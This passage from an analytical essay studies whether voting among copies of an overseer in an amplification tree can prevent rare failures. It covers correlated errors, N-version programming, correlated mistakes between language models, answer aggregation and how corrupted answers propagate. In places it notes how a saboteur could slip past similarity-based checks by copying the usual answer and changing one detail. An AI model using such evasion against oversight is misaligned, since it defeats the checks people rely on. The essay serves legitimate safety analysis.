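Each tree has only ten questions on the first level below the root, so this would take many trees. A thousand root questions would provide 10,000 at that level. Running the thousand trees in full would take about as many model calls as one standard tree. Developers could avoid most of that work by following a few random branches down from each root and having the trained model answer the other subquestions directly.

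Fresh copies would then answer 10,000 questions from each level without knowing how deep they came from. Suppose the copies get one question in 1,000 wrong on the first level, or about ten in all. If the depth factor r is 1.5, they would get about 76 wrong on the bottom level, an obvious difference. If r is 1.1, they would get about 16 wrong, which could easily be due to chance. Yet an r of 1.1 more than doubles the failure rate over nine levels.

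Loss of cooperation would be too rare to count in this way. Developers could instead look for near misses and compare the highest failure probabilities on each level. If those probabilities rose steadily with depth, developers would have a warning before any copy failed on most attempts.

They could also find out why questions become more dangerous by giving some copies a deep question alone and others the same question together with the one it came from. If the second group made far fewer mistakes, lost context would be the main problem, and nodes could pass on more of it. However, longer messages might also leave more room for a failure input.

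Finally, developers could check whether questions are still changing at the sixth level by comparing trees that started from very different roots. If the questions on the fifth and sixth levels look alike and copies fail on them equally often, three more levels will probably produce similar questions and failure rates. If the failure rate is still rising at the sixth level, the billion questions at the bottom of the standard tree would be outside the range the developers had tested.

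## Whether copies of one person fail on the same questions

How much voting can reduce a tree's failure rate depends on whether copies who get the same question fail together. Developers wouldn't know this even if they knew the failure rate at every level. The commenter who was puzzled by the purely random saboteurs in Christiano's voting scheme also asked where failures would come from if the tree's questions were too small to corrupt the overseer.

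A real overseer would probably have both chance failures and input-driven ones, and how well voting works depends on the proportions.

### The failures that voting leaves behind

Suppose each copy fails at rate p, and a fraction c of these failures come from questions on which every copy fails. The rest strike each copy independently. If c is small, a vote among three copies goes wrong with probability of about

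cp + 3p².

Adding voters can make the second term arbitrarily small, but it doesn't change cp, so the *shared fraction*, c, limits how low the group's failure rate can go. If p is one in a million and 1 percent of failures are shared, the rate can't fall below 10⁻⁸, which leaves about 11 failures in the standard tree.

| Shared fraction (c) | Failures in the standard tree that no vote removes | Chance of at least one |
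| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1,111 | practically 100% |
| 10% | 111 | practically 100% |
| 1% | 11 | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 67% |
| 0.01% | 0.11 | 11% |
| 0.001% | 0.011 | 1.1% |

With three voters, independent failures would spoil only about 0.003 votes in the whole tree. Shared failures are the larger problem if they make up more than three in a million of all failures. This calculation is therefore very reassuring only to someone who already believes that c is almost zero.

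### Questions that are hard for everyone

Most questions will defeat some copies but not others. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), written for NASA, works out the general case. It studies N-version programming, in which several people independently write programs to the same specification and a computer takes the majority output. For each input, Eckhardt and Lee considered the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. This proportion corresponds to f(q), the probability that a copy of the overseer fails on question q.

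If n copies vote and n is odd, the group fails on q with probability

Σ C(n, k) × f(q)ᵏ × (1 − f(q))ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where the sum is over every k greater than n/2 and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies from n. The group's failure rate is the average of this over all questions.

Two copies given the same random question both fail with a probability equal to the average of f(q)², which is

p² + Var(f),

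where Var(f) is the variance of f(q) across questions. Independence would give p² alone. So copies fail independently only if the variance is zero, meaning that every question is equally likely to make a copy fail. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications.

The variance can be much larger than p². Suppose one question in 100,000 makes a tenth of the copies fail and the rest make none fail. Then p is one in a million, and two independent copies would both fail on one question in a trillion. Two of these copies both fail on one question in 10 million. The copies don't influence each other, but seeing one fail is strong evidence that the question is a hard one, so the chance that the next copy fails rises from one in a million to one in ten.

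With this kind of dependence, voting still helps, but it takes more voters to reach a given failure rate. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, about 1 percent of inputs make some programs fail, but no input makes more than a tenth of them fail. A vote among five programs reduces the failure rate about a hundredfold, whereas it would reduce it more than 100,000-fold if failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen programs instead of five, and is possible because, on every input, most of the programs are right.

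The group's failure rate has a lower limit above zero only if at least half the copies fail on some questions. As the number of voters grows, the rate approaches the share of questions on which more than half the copies fail, plus half the share on which exactly half do. Eckhardt and Lee also constructed a case in which seven voters do better than five or nine. The first few extra voters mostly reduce failures on mildly difficult inputs, but beyond that, adding voters increases failures on the hardest inputs by more than it reduces them on the others.

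The most useful fact about an overseer is how often most of their copies fail on the same question. Copies of one person differ from a group of people in this respect. Suppose one person in seven has a mistaken belief about gearboxes. On a question that depends on it, a large group of different people will usually outvote the mistake. But if the overseer holds this belief, nearly all the copies will get the question wrong.

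### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students wrote nine programs at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, all from the same specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another.

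A program entered the experiment once it had passed 200 random tests. Each program got a different set of tests, because a common set might have removed the faults that programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million simulated cases and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed 9,656 times, or on just under 1 percent of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

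The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, but forgot to check for 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the programmers' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry rather than to the specification. Using programmers from different universities didn't prevent shared faults, since the ones they had analysed involved programs from both. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others.

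Voting still helped a lot. A single program failed on average about once in 1,400 cases, and a majority vote of three programs failed about once in 25,000. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that the vote would have failed about once in 900,000.

Larger votes would have done better still. No more than eight programs ever failed together, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right on every one of the million cases. A vote among 27 copies of the worst program would have been wrong 9,656 times. The experiment is therefore fairly encouraging about groups of different people, but not about copies of one person.

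The result started a long argument. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his colleagues conjectured that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults before the programs entered use. They also cited their own experiment, in which programmers worked in six languages and only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

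Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), objected to counting identical faults, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. Some of the coincident failures in their own experiment came from mistakes in apparently unrelated parts of the programs. They added that nobody had tested the six-language programs for independence, and that the specification for those programs dictated much of the design. A separate NASA study of 20 programs on 921,000 inputs had also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Voting among three programs in that study reduced the average failure rate from 0.6 percent to 0.02 percent.

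One criticism, from a former student of Avizienis, was that a group should count as failing only if most of its members give similar wrong answers, because otherwise the disagreement is visible. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no output has failed too. That is right for an aircraft, but the criticism matters more for a tree, which can treat disagreement as a refusal and try the question another way. Copies that fail in different ways are therefore much less dangerous than copies that agree on one wrong answer, as a common misconception would lead them to do.

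In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) found that in every controlled experiment they knew of, using several versions was more reliable on average than using one. The gain varied greatly, and some groups of three in the 1986 experiment were less reliable than some single programs. The question is practical again now that language models can write extra versions cheaply, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with this.

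### Asking one person twice

Nuclear safety analysts have long refused to multiply human error rates as if people failed independently. In Swain and Guttmann's method, an analyst who judges that one error makes the next more likely chooses a level of dependence. If a person would normally make the second error with probability h, the probability after a first error becomes

- (1 + 19h)/20 for low dependence,
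- (1 + 6h)/7 for moderate dependence,
- (1 + h)/2 for high dependence,
- 1 for complete dependence.

When h is tiny, even low dependence means that the second error follows the first about 5 percent of the time. In the standard tree, with a failure rate of one in a million, two copies with low dependence would both fail on about 56 questions. The equations came largely from judgment, so they indicate how cautious experienced analysts are but do not measure c.

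The NRC's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis* (2005) suggests that analysts not set the joint probability of all the human errors in one accident sequence below about 10⁻⁵, since some overlooked event could cause them all. With that limit, the standard tree would have about 11,000 failed votes, however many copies took part. The limit is meant for control-room crews in an emergency and is probably too pessimistic for people pricing timing belts. But the reason for it applies at least as strongly to copies, because they have more in common than the members of a crew do.

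The closest human data on copies come from experiments in which people answer the same question twice. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Half gave a second guess immediately and half gave one three weeks later. Averaging a person's two guesses improved accuracy, but an immediate second guess helped only about a tenth as much as a guess from someone else, and a second guess after three weeks helped about a third as much.

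These ratios give a rough estimate of how much of a person's error repeats. Suppose that a person's guess differs from the group's average guess by a stable error with variance B plus a momentary error with variance W. Averaging two guesses by the same person reduces the squared error by W/2, while averaging guesses by two people reduces it by (B + W)/2. The ratio of the first reduction to the second is W/(B + W), so a ratio of one tenth means that 90 percent of the variance is stable, and a ratio of one third means that 67 percent is. Errors that the whole group shares also repeat, but this estimate doesn't include them.

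The three-week figure is probably the better comparison, because people who guess again immediately remember their first answer, while a fresh copy wouldn't.

Dennie van Dolder and Martijn van den Assem found a similar pattern in *The wisdom of the inner crowd in three large natural experiments* (2018), which used 1.2 million observations from guessing competitions with prizes. Averaging many guesses by one person was barely better than averaging two guesses by different people. Under the same simple model, this means about half of the variance is stable.

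If between half and two thirds of an overseer's failures were shared, voting would leave between 560 and 740 of the standard tree's 1,100 failures. However, ignorance about airports is a poor model of a rare failure by a careful person. A person probably won't repeat a slip such as reading 410 as 140, even if their guesses about airports hardly change. The studies are better evidence about misled nodes, whose errors come from what the overseer believes, and they suggest that voting will correct few of those errors.

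### Copies of a language model

In a practical tree, the copies would be calls to a trained model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often more than 350 language models made the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If a question has four options, models that picked a wrong answer at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

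*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion. More accurate models agree more often simply because more of their answers are right, so the paper introduces a measure of similarity that corrects for this. By that measure, the models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. The paper also found that a model acting as judge tends to favour models that resemble it, which is a problem for a tree in which copies approve one another's proposals.

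Both studies compare different models, so their results probably understate the problem for copies of a single model. The Towers of Hanoi experiment used repeated calls to one small model, and the first two answers were also wrong together more often than expected by chance.

These studies use questions that models often get wrong. Nobody has shown that the same correlations hold for failures that happen once in a million questions. The correlations could be weaker if such failures are mostly bad luck in the choice of words, or stronger if training has removed everything except a few deep misconceptions. Knight and Leveson raised the second possibility for their programs. About half of the faults that survived testing involved two or more programs, perhaps because testing catches individual slips more easily than mistakes that many people make.

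### The cost of showing that failures aren't shared

Developers can measure c by collecting questions that one copy failed and giving each of them to many fresh copies. If 300 such questions include none that most copies fail, c is probably below 1 percent. At one failure per million questions, collecting 300 failures takes about 300 million questions. Even with that result, the standard tree could still have 11 shared failures.

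To bring the chance of any shared failure in the tree below 1 percent, c would have to be below about nine in a million. Showing that c is this low would take about 330,000 failures, none of them shared, and finding that many would take about 3.3 × 10¹¹ questions, the same number testers would need to certify one copy working alone. Voting lets developers use a less reliable overseer, but they still need a test this large unless they have some other reason to believe that failures are independent.

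Software engineers ran into the same problem. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify the assumption that programs fail independently at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to treat it as an axiom. Littlewood and colleagues conclude from Eckhardt and Lee's result that nobody can claim a failure rate of one in a million for a pair of programs just because each fails once in a thousand, so someone has to measure the pair's failure rate.

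For a trained model, forecasts from near misses could make this somewhat easier, with the limits they have for single copies.

### Rewording the question

If copies of one overseer fail together too often, the easiest remedy is to give each copy a slightly different question. Paul Ammann and John Knight tried this with the missile programs, and how well it worked depended on the fault. According to Littlewood and colleagues, when a program had failed on some input, a slightly altered input made it fail again between 0 and 99 percent of the time.

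The same is probably true of people. An overseer who fails on seeing the phrase "not playing solitaire" would be safe with most other wordings, but one who believes that bad luck evens out will make the same mistake about the car however the question is worded. Language models are sensitive to wording, as Angell and colleagues found with harmful requests, so rewording may work better for models than for the people they imitate.

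A copy that reads a dangerous message to reword it may fail and corrupt every new version. It would be safer for the node that asks the question to write three versions from the start, since it already knows what it wants to find out. But its own misconceptions would still get into all three. If it wrongly believes that this model's gearbox always fails early, it will probably ask three questions that assume this.

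Rewording questions is attractive mainly because it keeps the single trusted overseer. Its main drawback is the extra time it takes, though it also occasionally reduces accuracy when a new version means something slightly different.

### Varying the copy

Developers could also change the condition of the copy who reads the question, instead of the question itself. Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, ran two copies of the same software on machines that were not in exactly the same state. In Littlewood and colleagues' account, this survived 82 percent of software failures, because many of them occurred only in particular states of the machine. If copies shared 18 percent of an overseer's failures, about 200 failures would remain in the standard tree at a failure rate of one in a million.

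For a simulated person, varying the state could mean using copies from different days or giving them different background reading. Another guess is more useful after three weeks, which suggests that this would help a little. For a language model, developers could vary the instructions or make its word choices more random.

Varying the copies can be worthwhile even if it makes each copy less reliable. Suppose the overseer fails once in a million questions and 1 percent of failures are shared. Suppose also that varying the copies makes each one fail ten times as often but reduces the rate of shared failures from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹. With three voters, the expected number of failures in the standard tree falls from 11 to about 1.4, because the other two voters almost always outvote an independent failure.

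Developers chose the overseer based on how that person behaves when rested and well briefed. They know less about how the same person behaves after a bad night or an afternoon of reading manifestos. They would need to test each state in which they run copies, and a state different enough to break a shared misconception may also weaken the person's commitment to the project. The method then assumes that the overseer is trustworthy in all of these states.

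### Using different people

Different people offer the best hope of correcting a mistaken belief. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends Eckhardt and Lee's theory to programs that come from deliberately different methods. If persons A and B fail on question q with probabilities fᴬ(q) and fᴮ(q), they both fail on a random question with probability

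pᴬpᴮ + Cov(fᴬ, fᴮ).

The covariance is positive if the same questions are hard for both people, and negative if questions that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. If it is negative, the two people fail together less often than if they were independent. Littlewood reaches the same conclusion for hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*. Copies of one person can't have a negative covariance, because for them the covariance is a variance.

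Suppose a mechanic, an accountant and a lawyer each fail on one question in a thousand, but never on the same ones. A majority vote among them would always be right. Voting could work for ordinary mistakes about cars, taxes and contracts. It is much less promising for messages that exploit something most humans share, such as fear of torture, and these are among the failure inputs that worry Udell most.

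Adding people can also make the group worse if they are less careful than the original overseer. Suppose the overseer fails once in a million questions, two colleagues each fail once in a thousand, and the colleagues share a tenth of their failures. The colleagues would wrongly outvote the overseer about once in 10,000 questions, a hundred times as often as the overseer alone would fail. The developers would have to find several people of nearly equal reliability and test each one.

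Keeping people separate also has a drawback. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 airliner because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. In a tree, people who can't discuss an ambiguous question may answer different questions without noticing, but if they discuss it, they may talk one another into the same error.

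The larger problem with drawing on several people is that the tree no longer models one person's judgment, which is the idea of HCH. Anyone who relies on the tree has to trust every possible majority of the group. Developers who mainly want correct answers may not mind, but those who chose an overseer because of the overseer's values and willingness to be corrected would have to find the same qualities in everyone else. People selected for these shared qualities may also have similar blind spots.

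Copies of different people may still fail on the same questions. If developers train imitators of five people from the same language model, each imitator may inherit that model's errors along with its person's habits. Starting from five different language models would help, but the results of Kim, Garg and colleagues suggest that the most capable models would still share many errors.

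## Whether voting works when a question has many good answers

Even copies who never fail on the same questions can't outvote a bad answer without a way to tell which of their answers count as the same. This is easy for computers. Three working processors that add 410 to 2,490 all return 2,900, and a program can compare the outputs digit by digit. But three copies of a careful person deciding what to ask a mechanic about an old car will probably write three different, equally acceptable lists of questions.

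### Ninety-nine good answers and one bad one

Christiano's example is a question with 99 good answers and one bad one. Each copy picks one of the hundred at random, so a single copy fails 1 percent of the time. Voting can't lower this rate if copies with good answers can't recognize one another's answers as good. With three copies, there is a 97 percent chance that all three answers differ, and the program has to pick one at random. Adding more copies doesn't help, because the bad answer is as likely as any other to get the most votes.

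Counting identical answers can even make the result worse. Suppose that 90 percent of copies give a good answer, spread evenly over the 99 good answers, while 10 percent give the same bad one. Among a hundred copies, the bad answer gets about ten votes and each good answer about one, so the bad answer nearly always wins. This could easily happen in practice, since good advice takes many forms while a common misconception tends to lead to the same conclusion.

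Voting can work even when voters propose different answers, as long as they can tell good proposals from bad ones more often than chance. A copy who wanted to ask the mechanic about rust can still see that a question about the gearbox is sensible. Christiano's three-copy scheme relies on this, because it counts how many copies approve of each proposal instead of how many had the same idea.

### How good the judges have to be

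Chen, Pan and Li (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, prove a similar result for knockout tournaments. A language model writes many candidate answers and compares them in pairs, and the winner of each pair advances. If the model sometimes writes a correct answer, and does better than chance when comparing a correct answer with an incorrect one, the chance of a wrong final answer falls towards zero as the tournament grows. Chen and colleagues also analyse a league, which ranks candidates by their average win rate so that one unlucky comparison doesn't eliminate a good answer.

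How large a tournament has to be depends heavily on the judge. Let e be the share of bad answers among the candidates, and let g be the probability that the judge picks the good answer when a good and a bad one meet. After one round, the share of bad answers is

e² + 2e(1 − e)(1 − g).

When two good answers meet, it doesn't matter which wins, so the copies never have to agree on one. If e is small, each round multiplies it by about 2(1 − g). Starting from the 1 percent in Christiano's example, getting below one failure in a million takes:

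| Judge picks the good answer (g) | Rounds | Candidate answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | impossible | – |
| 55% | 88 | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 60% | 42 | 4 × 10¹² |
| 75% | 14 | 16,384 |
| 90% | 6 | 64 |
| 99% | 3 | 8 |

With a weak judge, repeating each comparison takes far less work than adding candidates. If a judge is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of about 130 independent judgments is right about 99 percent of the time. Eight candidates and about 900 judgments can then replace four trillion candidates. This works only if the judgments are independent.

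Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, studied tasks such as writing formal proofs and fast code for graphics chips, where a program can score every attempt and the system keeps the best one. Adding more independent agents soon stopped helping. With a budget of 100 agents, ten teams of ten beat 100 lone agents on 10 of 12 tasks, and they beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried one. Lone agents produced poor results on average, while the single large team produced only one result, leaving nothing to choose from. A tree whose copies talk before they vote faces a similar trade-off between the quality of its answers and the number it can choose from.

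### A million steps with one right move each

The strongest success for voting is still MAKER, the system Meyerson and colleagues used to solve the million-move Towers of Hanoi. This task suits voting unusually well. Most positions in the puzzle allow three legal moves, but the prompt contained a rule that leaves only one, which is to move the smallest disk clockwise on every other turn and, in between, make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Meyerson and colleagues also knew in advance how to divide the work, with one move per call. They state informally that their method requires a correct answer to be likely at every step and no wrong answer to be more likely. The example with 90 percent good copies fails this condition because each of the 99 good answers is less common than the bad one.

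The cost grows only slightly faster than the length of the task. For s steps it is proportional to s × ln s, so a task a thousand times as long as this one would cost about 1,500 times as much. But there has to be a vote after every step. If each step went wrong 1 percent of the time and each call made 1,000 moves before a vote, a call would get every move right only once in about 23,000 attempts. By the paper's formula, the whole solution would then cost more than 10,000 times as much as with a vote after every move. A long answer to an open question has a similar problem, because its author makes hundreds of small choices, many of which have several right options.

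MAKER's rule of discarding very long answers also suits this puzzle, because one move never needs a long explanation and answers longer than about 700 tokens (words or pieces of words) were wrong about 10 percent of the time. Length would be a much poorer sign of error in research plans, where a good answer may be short or long.

The step that needed 18 votes shows how the rule for matching answers can affect a vote. In two of the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues printed, the model mistook the bottom disk on one peg for the top one and therefore chose the same illegal move. But one answer put the moved disk at the bottom of its new pile and the other put it on top, so the program counted them as different answers. Comparing only the moves would have combined their votes. The right answer won, but exact matching made this easier by splitting the votes for the illegal move.

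### Harder steps and bad histories

The same kind of voting does much worse on a less regular puzzle. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) used Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of coloured pieces have to change places. They again put the strategy in the prompt, asked for one move per call and accepted a move once it led by three votes. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle 76 percent of the time with 11 pieces on each side, 16 percent with 12 and never with 13, although the 13-piece version takes only 195 moves. On a few steps the model was wrong more than half the time, usually because it lost a piece while copying out a long row of identical ones, and voting on such steps tends to confirm the mistake.

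Pushkin and Abbé improved the results by making the model look ahead. If the first votes on a step disagree, the model predicts the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the one before it. The system then takes a new vote on what these predictions imply for the current step. This raised o4-mini's success rates to 100, 56 and 76 percent but used roughly four to five times as many tokens. The method works only if the first votes disagree. On the largest puzzle they gave GPT-5.2, the first 17 votes were so often unanimous and wrong that they had to draw 70 instead.

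More context can also do harm. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had stayed at 99 percent per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of the runs to contain a mistake.

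To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The largest models handled a long history almost perfectly when it was correct, but errors still made them less accurate. Removing old turns from the conversation helped, while majority voting helped only marginally. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were not affected, so the problem may be smaller in newer systems.

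An amplification tree has some built-in protection because each node starts fresh and never sees other copies' mistakes on unrelated questions. But a node that asks ten subquestions one after another builds up a history, as does a group that keeps a shared plan. Settling each vote before the next step and passing on only the winning answer, as MAKER does, is therefore safer.

The running total has one right value at every turn, but Sinha and colleagues point out that in more complex tasks, a model can depart from the plan it was given and still be right. A vote that compares each step with the plan would then reject correct work.

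### Combining summaries and research reports

Several recent methods replace exact matching with looser comparisons. Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, convert every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A program then groups similar answers and picks the one closest to the centre of the largest group. On mathematics problems, this scored up to 17 percentage points higher than picking an answer at random, and on programming problems up to 4 points higher. On news summaries, it gained only about one point on a measure of how many words a summary shares with a reference text, though that measure may undervalue good paraphrases.

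Ontalvilla and colleagues also asked a model to pick the most consistent answer from the whole set, but its choices often got worse as the number of answers grew. *ModeX* (2026) also groups answers by similarity and reports better results than other selection methods on summaries, code and mathematics.

Comparing answers by similarity may not reliably identify rare failures. Two repair estimates are nearly identical in wording if they differ only in pricing the timing belt at 410 or 140 euros, while two sensible plans for choosing a car may share hardly any words. A saboteur could therefore go unnoticed by copying the usual answer and changing one crucial detail.

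For long research tasks, developers mostly merge answers instead of choosing one. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), Lee, Yen and colleagues run several agents on the same question, then have another agent search their work and write the final answer. This beat existing ways of combining answers by up to 10.3 percent on two deep research tasks, but that figure doesn't measure the gain over a single answer. The "Heavy Mode" in *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) also combines several agents' reports into one.

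*O-Researcher* (2026) does compare against a single agent. GPT-5's score for research reports rose from 42.92 to 49.60 when several agents worked in parallel. However, the agents divided the question among themselves instead of each answering all of it, so the gain is evidence for splitting questions but provides little evidence about voting.

These scores also can't show whether merging prevents rare disasters. On a 100-point scale, eliminating one disastrous report in a million would raise the average by at most 0.0001 points. Merging might even increase the risk, because an agent that reads ten reports will encounter a corrupted one about ten times as often as an agent that reads one. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), which treats MAKER as an example of the error correction it studies, excludes general debate between models from its analysis because the messages can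 be persuasive and "sometimes confidently wrong". Research reports can also be persuasive and confidently wrong.

### Questions a tree could put to a vote

Many questions near the bottom of a tree have one right answer or can easily be rephrased so that they do. For example, a question about what a mechanic charges for a timing belt has one right answer if it names the garage and the date. For estimates, the tree can take the median instead of requiring identical numbers. If three copies put the repair bill at 2,900, 2,750 and 140 euros, the median is 2,750. As long as two of the three estimates are reasonable, the median falls within the range of those two. The tree doesn't need a vote when a program can test the answer, as with computer code or a formal proof.

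The harder cases are higher in the tree, where each node has to split its question into parts and there are usually many good ways to do that. Even if every question on the bottom level were about a price or a date, the standard tree would contain about 111 million of these nodes.

Meyerson and colleagues tried voting on such choices in a follow-up on multiplying large numbers. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, and others voted until one proposal had enough support. Agents also voted on the solutions. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95 percent of those with two six-digit numbers. A multiplication can be split in many ways, so the voters didn't need to have the same idea. But a wrong split is much easier to recognize in arithmetic than in a question about what would make someone's life go well. Meyerson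 and colleagues leave steps that require new ideas and plans largely to future work.

For open questions, an experiment could measure how well copies recognize bad answers. Developers would choose questions where they can establish what a good answer looks like, such as repair decisions whose outcome is already known. They would have some copies answer honestly and instruct others to write a harmful answer that looks good. Many fresh copies would then compare each harmful answer with the honest ones, without knowing which was which.

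The developers should calculate g separately for each harmful answer, because the average can be misleading. An average of 90 percent could mean that judges are right nine times in ten about every harmful answer, so repeated judgments would catch practically all of them. It could also mean that judges always reject nine harmful answers in ten and always prefer the tenth, which would then win every vote.

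As in the test for shared failures, a clean result on 300 harmful answers would still allow about 11 failures in the standard tree. Even this estimate assumes that real failures are no more convincing than the planted ones. The result would probably differ between kinds of question. For example, voting might work well on how to split a repair estimate but fail on questions about values.

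## Whether one corrupted answer reaches the root

Eleven bad answers among 1.1 billion may do no harm if the nodes above them ignore, correct or outweigh them. The pass-on probability, s, is the chance that a corrupted answer corrupts the node that receives it. If s is ½ at all nine steps, a bad answer at the bottom has a 1 in 512 chance of reaching the root. If s is 1/10, the chance is one in a billion.

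### A threshold at one in ten

Let xₕ be the probability that a node h levels above the bottom gives a corrupted answer. On the bottom level, x₀ = p. A higher node gives a good answer only if it doesn't fail by itself and none of its b subanswers corrupts it. If these events are independent,

xₕ₊₁ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − s × xₕ)ᵇ.

With ten subquestions, a failure rate of one in a million and s = ½, the probability that an answer is corrupted rises at each level from the bottom to the root, taking the values 0.0001%, 0.0006%, 0.003%, 0.016%, 0.08%, 0.4%, 1.9%, 9%, 38% and 88%.

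While xₕ is small, the formula is close to

xₕ₊₁ ≈ p + bs × xₕ,

so each level multiplies the inherited risk by bs. If bs is below 1, the risk levels off near p/(1 − bs), however tall the tree is. If bs is above 1, the risk keeps growing until most of the highest nodes are corrupted. With ten subquestions, the threshold is s = 1/10.

| Pass-on probability (s) | bs | Root corrupted, standard tree | Root corrupted, twelve levels |
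| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 77,000 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 2.9% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 88% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 10 | practically 100% | practically 100% |

The threshold exists because each level has ten times as many failures as the level above it, but each of those failures is only s times as likely to reach the root. Most of the risk comes from the few nodes near the root when s is below the threshold, and from the bottom of the tree when s is above it. If questions also become more dangerous with depth, the risk grows when brs is above 1, where r is the depth factor. With r at 1.5, s would have to stay below 1/15.

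A bad answer has to pass through the top of the tree to corrupt the final answer, so extra care there is especially effective. Suppose s is ½ everywhere except at the root and the ten nodes just below it, which let through only one bad answer in a hundred. Those eleven nodes read 110 answers between them, and their extra care cuts the chance of a corrupted final answer from 88 percent to 0.09 percent. This assumes that these nodes can still recognize a bad answer after it has passed through seven others.

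### What one false subanswer does

The value of s depends partly on how a node combines its ten subanswers. Suppose each subanswer is "yes" or "no", and one is wrong. The table shows when the wrong subanswer changes the node's answer, and how often this happens if the other nine are independent and each has a 50 or 90 percent chance of being "yes".

| The node answers "yes" if | One false subanswer matters when | s at 50% | s at 90% |
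| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all ten say "yes" | the other nine all say "yes" | 0.2% | 39% |
| at least one says "yes" | the other nine all say "no" | 0.2% | 1 in a billion |
| at least six say "yes" | exactly five of the other nine say "yes" | 25% | 0.7% |

The first rule applies to a proof, because every step has to hold. A tree that builds a proof keeps only steps judged correct, so the other nine subanswers are nearly always "yes" and s is close to 1. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) analyses teams of AI agents under this rule, in which any undetected error spoils the result. If a coordinator detects each error with probability d, then s is 1 − d. A node with ten subanswers would have to catch more than nine errors in ten to stay below the threshold.

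The second rule applies to a search, such as asking whether any of ten garages has a gearbox in stock. If four have one, a single false "no" does no harm. If none do, one false "yes" sends the car's owner on a wasted trip, although one phone call could have exposed the error. A false "no" from the only garage with a gearbox is harder to catch, because someone would have to ask all ten again.

A majority is very safe when the evidence is lopsided but easily flipped when the evidence is nearly balanced. At 25 percent, s is well above the threshold.

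Averages don't fit the table, because one false subanswer always changes an average, usually by a little. If ten garages quote about 2,900 euros and one quote is 1,000 euros too low, the average falls by 100 euros. After nine levels of averaging ten answers, the error has shrunk by a factor of a billion. But the original error can be any size. If someone records one of the quotes as 290,000 euros, the average rises to about 31,600 euros, while the median hardly moves. Neither an average nor a median helps if all ten garages make the same mistake.

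### When looking further ahead makes decisions worse

Many hard questions alternate between the first two rules. For example, a plan is good if, for every problem that could arise, there is at least one way to deal with it. Suppose the levels of a tree alternate between "at least one" and "all", each node has ten subquestions, and the bottom answers are independent. If 20 percent of the bottom answers are "yes", the share of "yes" on the next six levels is 89, 32, 98 and 81 percent, then practically 100 percent on the last two. If 15 percent are "yes", the shares are 80, 11, 69, 3, 23 and practically 0 percent.

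The dividing line is at about 16.5 percent. If the true share is near that line, an overseer who says "yes" slightly too readily could reverse the final answer, even though no single mistake matters much. If the share is far from the line, thousands of mistakes may have no effect.

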